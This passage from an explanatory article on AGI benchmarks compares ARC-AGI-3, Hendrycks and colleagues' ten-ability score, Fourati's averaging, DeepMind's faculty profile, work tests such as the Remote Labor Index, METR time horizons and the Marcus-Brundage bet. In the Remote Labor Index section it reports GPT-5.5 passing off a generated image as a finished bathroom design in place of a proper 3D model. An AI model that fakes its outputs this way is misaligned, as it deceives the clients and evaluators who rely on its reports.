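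Astra improved much less on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many existing tests. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 61.2, barely ahead of Sol at 60.9 and behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7. A combined index can miss a new ability of the kind ARC-AGI-3 was designed to find. But a model that had become generally better at learning should have gained more than 0.3 points on such a broad set of tasks, unless those tasks depend mostly on knowledge that Sol already had.

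In late October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. With an adapter like OpenAI's, ARC-AGI-3 scores are already too close to the maximum to distinguish these newer models well, but on the Standard harness Astra scored 37 points below the maximum. ARC Prize now reports and labels both scores.

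The foundation has not settled on a successor. In September it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself. Either would be hard to score the way ARC Prize scores its games, because an open-ended task has no final level and no median player whose moves can be counted.

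## Scores against human cognitive abilities

ARC Prize's games test one kind of learning in depth, so a near-perfect score on them doesn't show what else Astra can do as well as a person. *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers a wider range, giving a model up to ten points for each of ten human abilities. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind most modern intelligence tests.

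### Ten abilities and how to test them

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups human cognitive abilities by how people's test scores correlate. Someone who remembers a list of words well usually also remembers a story well, so psychologists infer a common ability behind both. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, they arranged abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones in the middle, and a single general factor, called *g*, at the top.

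*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical abilities and divided the ten points for each remaining ability among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (finding a rule from examples), two each for deduction and theory of mind, and one each for planning and adaptation. The sample test for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out the rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or shape, when they are told only whether each choice was right.

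The paper provides task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so a developer can't simply train a model on the test. Anyone can grade a model by hand, and the group advises graders to reword questions in case a company has trained on similar ones. Two graders may reach different scores, a drawback the group accepts.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
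|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | induction, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | visual reasoning, scanning, half of perception |
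| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | speech sounds, rhythm, music, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Some copies of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a total of 58%, while the project's website gives 57%. The one-point difference comes from working memory, which is 5 in the summary table but adds up to 4 in the detailed table.

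GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from tasks with images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process when the group scored it. Much of the rest came from mathematics and reasoning.

GPT-4's zero for reasoning seems at odds with the Microsoft study, in which Bubeck could not distinguish the model's theory of mind from an adult's. One possible explanation is that the scale uses whole points, so a model that solves some of the problems can still score zero. Another is the choice of question. In the paper's sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it and walks to the cashier, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Like Ullman's altered stories, this question depends on an unstated fact about what people can see, and GPT-4 handled such questions less reliably than the classic tests.

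The tasks for long-term memory storage are ones a colleague would do without thinking about it, such as summarizing the end of a novel draft from yesterday or preparing a balance sheet in the format agreed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero because neither kept anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

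In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) estimated how hard it would be to close each gap between language models and people. They expected ordinary engineering to fix nearly everything except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced reasoning models. Models had already improved on a set of spatial puzzles, where GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against 88.9% for people. But Khoja and Hiscott were more confident about vision than was justified, since the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible.

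### Averages and a single zero

Hendrycks and colleagues score a system by taking an ordinary average across ten abilities, although they compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth therefore gets 90%. They note that such a system could still be functionally impaired by amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

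Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wanted a total that would reveal the weakness. He used a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of full marks, then

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

The exponent p sets how much high scores can offset low ones. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. In the example, the arithmetic mean is 90%, but the geometric mean is 0% because one of the scores is 0%.

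Fourati thought the arithmetic mean too lenient and the harmonic mean too strict, so he averaged the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. He used the version of the paper in which GPT-5 scored 58%.

| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
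| Fourati's score (average over p) | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0%. It is 16% because Fourati replaced every zero with one-millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. The result depends heavily on this floor. With a floor of one-hundredth, also close to zero, GPT-5's geometric mean rises to 39% and its final score from 24% to about 36%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to say which floor is right.

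The final score also depends mostly on one ability. Fourati simulated a model identical to GPT-5 except for a memory storage score of 30%. This change raises the ordinary average by only three points but more than doubles the score under his formula, to about 55%. Someone who thinks a mind without lasting memory is crippled may welcome this, but it means the 24% score reflects little about GPT-5 beyond its one zero, in memory storage.

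How finely the abilities are divided matters just as much. McGrew's list of 16 has a single ability called "long-term storage and retrieval", whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval separately. If the two were combined, GPT-5 would score 20% on the combined ability instead of having a zero, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine abilities would be 55%. Splitting an ability can lower the score. When Fourati recalculated the reasoning score from its five parts, GPT-5 fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% with the parts weighted equally, because it scored zero on the card-sorting skill, which is worth one point in a hundred. He took this as a sign that 24% is still too high, but it is at least as much a sign that averages of this kind tend to fall when abilities are divided more finely.

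Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2 (about 18% for GPT-5 Pro). This is weak support because nothing shows that the two measures use the same scale. Later models came close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-2 without a breakthrough in memory storage.

His argument against the ordinary average is still sound. The average works well for people because their abilities are correlated, so someone with a high average rarely scores zero on any of them. Language models' abilities don't follow this pattern.

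### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted every broad ability equally to reward breadth, and they say other weightings could be reasonable. Judging music counts for one point, the same as planning. A deaf mathematician could score at most 88%, after losing the ten auditory points and two more for auditory working memory.

Any reasonable weighting of the abilities leaves GPT-5 well short of 100% and well ahead of GPT-4. It would score 63% on the seven abilities other than vision, hearing and speed, and 52% if memory storage counted double.

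One weakness can lower several scores. Khoja and Hiscott report that on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test for people, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. GPT-5 may therefore have lost some of its induction points because of difficulty reading images, which had already lowered its scores for visual processing and working memory. Vision has more influence on the total than its ten points suggest, even though the abilities are weighted equally.

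### Human test theory applied to machines

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) expresses surprise that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using psychologists' technical meaning of the term. Hendrycks and colleagues use more of the psychology than most, but their total is not *g*, which psychologists calculate from how scores vary together across many people. The group scored only two models, and took only the list of abilities from the theory.

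The evidence for that list of abilities comes from people, and the list may not suit a machine. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. No person could have both scores, because people have to remember the mathematics they learn. For GPT-5, the equivalent of storing memories happened during training and stopped when training ended. Repeating a series of digits tests how much a person can hold in mind, but a language model has the digits in its input throughout, so the same task can measure something different in a model.

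*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes three uses of such scores. A score can describe how a system did on certain tasks, which requires only that the grader add it up correctly. Using it to measure memory or reasoning requires evidence that the tasks depend on that ability in machines as they do in people. Using it to predict performance elsewhere requires checking the prediction on new cases. The paper cites a study that ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires. The ranking did not match the models' behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism it was reversed. Questionnaires about attitudes aren't ability tests, so this is only a warning for Hendrycks and colleagues, but they have not yet supplied the evidence for the second and third uses. They also say their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI could automate.

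Aguilera Briones rated the definition highly for drawing on a century of test construction and for naming a precise comparison group, well-educated adults. He found one gap that matters for claims about AGI. The definition doesn't state whether an ability counts if the model shows it only when asked. He also thinks the choices made for AI, such as how to adapt the tests and weight the abilities, should be disclosed, even though psychologists developed the underlying theory without trying to reach a verdict on AI.

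The table also has no row for people, so a reader can't tell whether 57% is far below an ordinary adult's score or only moderately below it. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested skill, not a typical graduate. Most graduates would fall short, for example at calculus or at keeping a beat.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

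Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) tries to fix problems in earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which it says miss parts of human thought and lack solid comparisons with people. Shane Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, who had worked on the "Levels of AGI" grid, also worked on this paper. It too lists ten abilities, but draws them more widely from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic, and the last two in the table combine several of the others.

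| Faculty | What it covers | Closest match in *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | taking in images, sound and text | visual and auditory processing |
| Generation | producing text, speech and actions | writing, image generation, voice |
| Attention | focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions | none |
| Learning | acquiring knowledge and skills | long-term memory storage |
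| Memory | keeping information over time | storage, retrieval, general knowledge |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions | on-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition | monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | avoiding invented facts, in part |
| Executive functions | planning, resisting impulses, switching approach | planning, adaptation |
| Problem solving | finding solutions in a particular field | mathematics, in part |
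| Social cognition | understanding social situations and responding well | theory of mind |

Speed is missing because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and the group would measure it separately.

They propose testing a system in three stages:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate one faculty where possible. An independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
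2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school and who represent the population.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms. The ten percentages, with their margins of error, form its cognitive profile.

A profile has no total score, which avoids disputes about how to average the results. The group instead describes some possible profiles. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties does at least as well as half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone.

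Kahn reports that the group suggested the median on all ten faculties as the minimum for AGI. The paper says only that a system above that line is likely to do well in many real-world contexts, and that one lagging behind people in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger, but the typical adult would still fall short.

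The protocol has not produced any results yet, and the profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests cover these abilities too unevenly to use, especially learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They add that many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on them. DeepMind announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities that existing tests cover least.

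### Whether outside memory should count

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree most clearly with Burnell and colleagues about tools. A chatbot can appear to remember if the software around it keeps a long record of earlier conversations and gives it to the model again. It can avoid inventing facts by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call both "capability contortions", meaning that a strength is covering for a weakness. They argue that long records take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that searching a database can't replace learning from experience. They suggest that real memory might take the form of a small add-on network that keeps adjusting the model as it works.

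Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because their framework concerns what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. They also doubt that outsiders can separate a model from its surroundings when companies disclose so little. They acknowledge that, under this approach, a better harness makes a model more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A test of memory for history has to forbid online searches, because a system that looks up dates is also showing its skill at searching. At a minimum, they want the people in the sample to have the same tools as the system.

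The sample tasks of Hendrycks and colleagues fit Burnell's approach better than their discussion does. A system that saved notes yesterday and read them today could summarise the novel draft, and the user would not care where the notes were kept. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case with tasks where notes help little, such as getting better at a craft through months of practice. A test lasting months would show whether notes are enough, without first having to decide whether the mechanism counts.

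Tools could add at most 14 points to GPT-5's score, ten for memory storage and four for avoiding invented facts. That would bring it to 71%, with most of the remaining gaps in vision, hearing, speed and working memory.

### Models since GPT-5

The scores stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A copy of the project's website from August 2026 lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the published scores. Fourati applied his formula to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models, but used 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, so those results aren't comparable. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the public evidence about the model with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed, but did not grade it on the ten abilities.

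Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out hidden rules from feedback, suggests that it could earn some or all of the three reasoning points that GPT-5 missed. In OpenAI's own test, Astra invented facts much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might also earn some of the four points for avoiding hallucinations. Neither result bears on the ten points for memory storage. The preserved reasoning and compaction that raised Astra's game scores retain information only within a single task, which Hendrycks and colleagues would class as working memory.

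In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Even a model with full marks on the other nine abilities would need more than half of the storage points to exceed 95%, so his forecast depends largely on progress in continual learning.

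## Performance on professional work

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left job skills out of their score, while OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by how well a system does economically valuable work. Showing that a model meets the Charter's definition would require results from most kinds of paid work, on whole jobs done without supervision, with failures rare enough for an employer to depend on the model. It would also require results from people paid to do the same jobs, since a system must outperform them to meet the definition. None of the leading tests of work meets all these requirements, though several meet some.

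OpenAI's Charter doesn't limit work to what people do at a computer. If jobs like nursing and plumbing count, a language model without a body can't meet its definition of AGI. The main tests all cover digital work, so even perfect scores on them would support only a claim about digital work.

### Work judged against a professional's

The test most favourable to the models is GDPval, from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. An expert does each task, which takes about seven hours on average. Experts then compare that work with the model's and pick the better one or call a tie.

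*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, gives the best result as of February 2026. Experts preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% a tie, which meets the definition of "outperform" on those tasks. But each task provides all the necessary information in one prompt and allows one submission, with no client to question and no half-finished files from other projects to sort through. The preference rate also counts all losses equally, so a quote with clumsy formatting counts the same as one with the wrong price, though only the second could lose the company a customer.

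OpenAI's launch tables for Astra contain no GDPval score. The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. It puts every model in the same harness, and in February it used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge pairs of outputs. The resulting Elo ratings rank the models against one another and include no human work, so a model can top the ranking without matching a professional.

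Models do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which also compares their work with people's. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. A model gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators each decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

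In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded at the cheaper ones. By July 2026 the best rate had risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the rise may come from the harness, which now allows up to 24 hours per project and has a second agent criticise the work before submission. These results predate Astra.

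The kind of output probably explains much of the gap between 74% and 15.8%. GDPval mostly asks for text and office documents, while the Remote Labor Index asks for 3D models, animations, music and floor plans. When the index launched, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent submitted an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, think many failures happened because agents could not check their own work by looking or listening. That explanation fits GPT-5's low marks for vision and hearing.

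Scoring this work is also hard for an AI. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.25% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to rank models, as GDPval-AA does, but it can't show how close they are to people.

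### Astra's scores

OpenAI's launch post gives Astra's results on three other tests of work:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | not given | not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | not given | 48.7% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 17.4% |

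The tests differ in what counts as a success, so a higher number in one row does not mean Astra is better at that kind of work.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes 108 long tasks on a desktop computer. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, noticing an email that arrives midway and changes the task, and asking the user about an inconsistency. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the partial score gives credit for each one reached. In June 2026 the best model, Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. On the longest tasks, its partial scores stayed high but it finished almost none.

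Astra's 72.6% includes partial credit, and OpenAI measured it itself on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. The launch post gives no figure for fully completed tasks, which would matter more under the Charter's definition, because an employee isn't reimbursed for a nearly finished expense claim. The XLANG team measured a median human time of about 1.6 hours per task and had two annotators complete each task to check that it was possible. This shows that the tasks are fair, but it doesn't give a success rate for ordinary users. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, so it is probably faster than people on the tasks it completes.

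*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the widest range of occupations. A group led by the University of California, Berkeley, built its 1,490 tasks in 55 fields with more than 250 professionals, who contributed projects they had already finished, often over days or weeks. Programs do most of the grading by comparing the agent's output with the expert's. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to score anything. For example, instructions for a cutting machine get zero if the tool would collide with the workpiece, however accurate the rest is.

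The best full-pass rate in the paper is 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and that system passed none of the 38 hardest tasks. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra's 59.3% is the share of tasks passed or an average with partial credit. It is probably an average, judging by the results for Fable 5, which appears in both sources. In the paper, Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks, and its average scores on the three levels of difficulty work out at about 40% overall. OpenAI gives it 48.7%, which is closer to the average score. However, OpenAI may have used a different harness or set of tasks, in which case the comparison would not hold.

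Agents' Last Exam includes human work only in its answer key. The results table doesn't include a second expert attempting the same projects, so it doesn't show how often one professional would reproduce another's work closely enough to pass.

Astra's lead is clearest on AutomationBench, which Shepard and Salimans (2026) wrote for Zapier, a company that connects business applications. An agent might have to update a customer database, an inbox and a calendar while following a policy document and ignoring misleading records. It also has to find out for itself how to operate each application. A program checks only whether the right data ended up in the right place. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the public version has 600 tasks in six areas of business, and a model gets no credit for conditions that were true before it started.

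No model reached 10% on AutomationBench in April 2026, but Astra scored 41.4% in September. Zapier ran the test itself, according to a post by the company's Wade Foster, reproduced in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. Foster and OpenAI agree on Astra's score, but Foster gives Sol 28.8% and OpenAI gives it 18.1%. They may have used different settings, or different measures, since the benchmark produces both partial scores and strict verdicts (*Object-Oriented Harness*, 2026). Astra leads Sol by at least 12 points either way. Both sources compare models only with other models, so the results show rapid progress but not how well an office worker would do.

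Epoch AI has tested models more directly, by giving them its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used tasks that people at the institute do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and applied the standards they would apply to a colleague. Astra and Fable 5.1 scored highest, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested the two companies' newer models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee. One research institute is a tiny sample of the economy, and its staff wrote both the tasks and the criteria. But they tested whether an employer would accept the work, which is close to the Charter's question.

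### How long a task a model can finish

Most of these tests measure the share of tasks a model completes. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, instead reports the length of the tasks a model can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt them and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes.

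The curve has roughly this form, where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 1. A 12-hour task then has a 50% chance of success. For an 80% chance, t / h can be at most 1/4, so the task can take a person at most 3 hours. For a 99% chance, the limit is about 7 minutes. At 80%, the chance that five independent 3-hour tasks all succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A tool that works half the time may still satisfy a manager who has to check every result, because each success saves 12 hours. But the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" suggests the standard for an employee, who would not keep a job after failing half of their assignments.

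The 12 hours in the example is METR's approximate figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and it is the latest that can be used with much confidence. METR put the next major model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This measure also saturates, even though it has no maximum score. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and a very capable model fails few. The result is then a lower bound, and small changes in the choice of tasks or the fitted curve can shift the estimate a lot.

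A model's horizon does not apply to every kind of job, though people often read it as the length of any job the model can do. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer less than 11.5 hours. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon applied to them, the model would have at least an even chance on each and so would complete at least a quarter of the whole set, but its actual automation rate was 4.17%.

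METR's method assumes that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety also looked for this pattern and didn't find it. Success rates on its projects were flat or rose slightly with human time. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's horizons may well describe software work accurately, but they don't measure how much of the economy a model can handle, because outside software the length of a job is a poor guide to whether a model can do it.

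### Open-ended research

Research on AI itself is mostly software work, so it should suit these models better than designing bathrooms does. It is also more open-ended than the benchmark tasks, because the researcher has to decide which experiments would answer the question and when the evidence is good enough. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in their training data.

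The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, they got a similar outcome, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's model.

Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original authors may have been inclined to prefer their own approach, though they were also best placed to spot a weak experiment. The study predates Astra, so it can't show what Astra would do. It does separate carrying out a piece of work from judging whether it is any good, two abilities that a test score usually combines. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 had a similar weakness, since they spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

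### Whether reaching AGI would change anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it is a mistake to search for a threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that a milestone should mark a point when something changes, as the first nuclear explosion did. The bomb's power was obvious without anyone having to adopt it, but an AI system affects the economy only after companies have found uses for it, reorganised their work around it, trained their staff and dealt with the legal risks. That takes years or decades, however capable the system is at release. No level of capability would therefore produce a sudden economic effect, and a company's announcement that it had reached AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

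This argument applies especially to the Charter's definition. If "outperform" means doing better in real jobs across the economy, people could confirm it only long after the system's release. Huang's test of a billion-dollar company has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the company's value depends on its customers as well as on the AI that runs it.

One reply is that capability and adoption are separate questions. A new drug can work before any doctor prescribes it, and a trial can show that it works. Morris and colleagues made a similar point when they objected to definitions that require deployment. On this view, whether a system can do most jobs better than people has an answer today, even if the economic effects are 20 years away. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and still say that it would not matter much when a system first gained this ability. Their argument is stronger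 as a warning about what to expect from AGI than as a reason to think that nobody could tell whether a system had the ability.

Slow growth in AI's economic impact could mean that companies are slow to use capable systems or that the systems are less capable than their benchmark scores suggest, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Hong and colleagues attribute part of the gap between scores and impact to the benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade and which developers sometimes train for. The Remote Labor Index can help separate the two explanations because a client only has to accept or refuse a finished piece of work, and no company has to reorganise. Evaluators still refused more than four-fifths of the best model's projects, which slow adoption cannot explain.

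Another difficulty is that the work will change. In Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed the rising scores on the Remote Labor Index as a contest between expanding AI capability and an expanding human comparative advantage. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people move to work that machines do less well. Even if a model had mastered most of the valuable work of 2025, the valuable work of 2030 might be different. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is already shifting, with larger budgets for projects that involve AI.

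Mazeika and colleagues see the automation of remote work as a way to tell general ability from a collection of learned skills. Electronic calculators replaced human calculators but could not learn the new jobs those people moved into. A system that could automate all current remote work, without merely having been trained for those tasks, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. A high score on a fixed set of 240 projects can't show whether a system has those skills. Testers would have to keep adding kinds of work that did not exist when developers trained the model, and see whether it learned them as quickly as the people moving into them.

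## Bets, forecasting questions and expert surveys

People arguing about AGI often accuse each other of moving the goalposts. A supporter can pick a definition after seeing what the newest model does well, and a sceptic can add a requirement each time a model meets the old one. Both are easy to spot when the criteria are written before the result, with a deadline and a judge. Testing a claim about AGI this way is also what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call confirmatory research.

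*2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that grades old forecasts, shows the difference. It rated Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" as "mostly false", and remarked that models' uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate. The programmer Victor Taelin predicted AGI by the end of 2025, but defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The post rated his prediction simply "false". It gave the same rating to Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A different system produced the Navier–Stokes proof about eight months after his deadline.

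### The terms of the Marcus-Brundage bet

In 2022, when Elon Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, Gary Marcus offered to bet against him. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, listed five tasks, including following a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. An AI would have to do three of them for Musk to win. Other experts added to the stake, but Musk had not replied by the time the article appeared. When Musk later forecast an AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*).

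Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years and expected fast progress, accepted a bet with Marcus. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

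At those odds, a bettor in Brundage's position breaks even at a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. He was risking less than this implies, because both men promised to donate their sums whoever won, so the result only decides who picks the charity. According to the post, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and should not be used to infer Marcus's beliefs. In January 2025, the combined forecast of 54 people on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Metaculus is a website that combines people's predictions.

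The tasks exclude anything physical, partly so that the result would not depend on robotics. According to the post, four are within reach of ordinary adults, two require experts and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". The grouping below follows the order of the list.

| | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | ordinary adults |
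| 2 | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | ordinary adults |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | ordinary adults |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | ordinary adults |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | experts |
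| 6 | Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description | experts |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | most proficient |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | most proficient |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | most proficient |
| 10 | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | most proficient |

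Tasks 7 to 9 also require "little or no human involvement". Ten unrelated programs would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed. A mutually agreed panel of judges decides whether each task was feasible at modest cost, for which the post suggests $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. Nobody needs to have completed a task for it to count, so Brundage can't lose a point merely because a task has no commercial value.

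### The ten tasks and current systems

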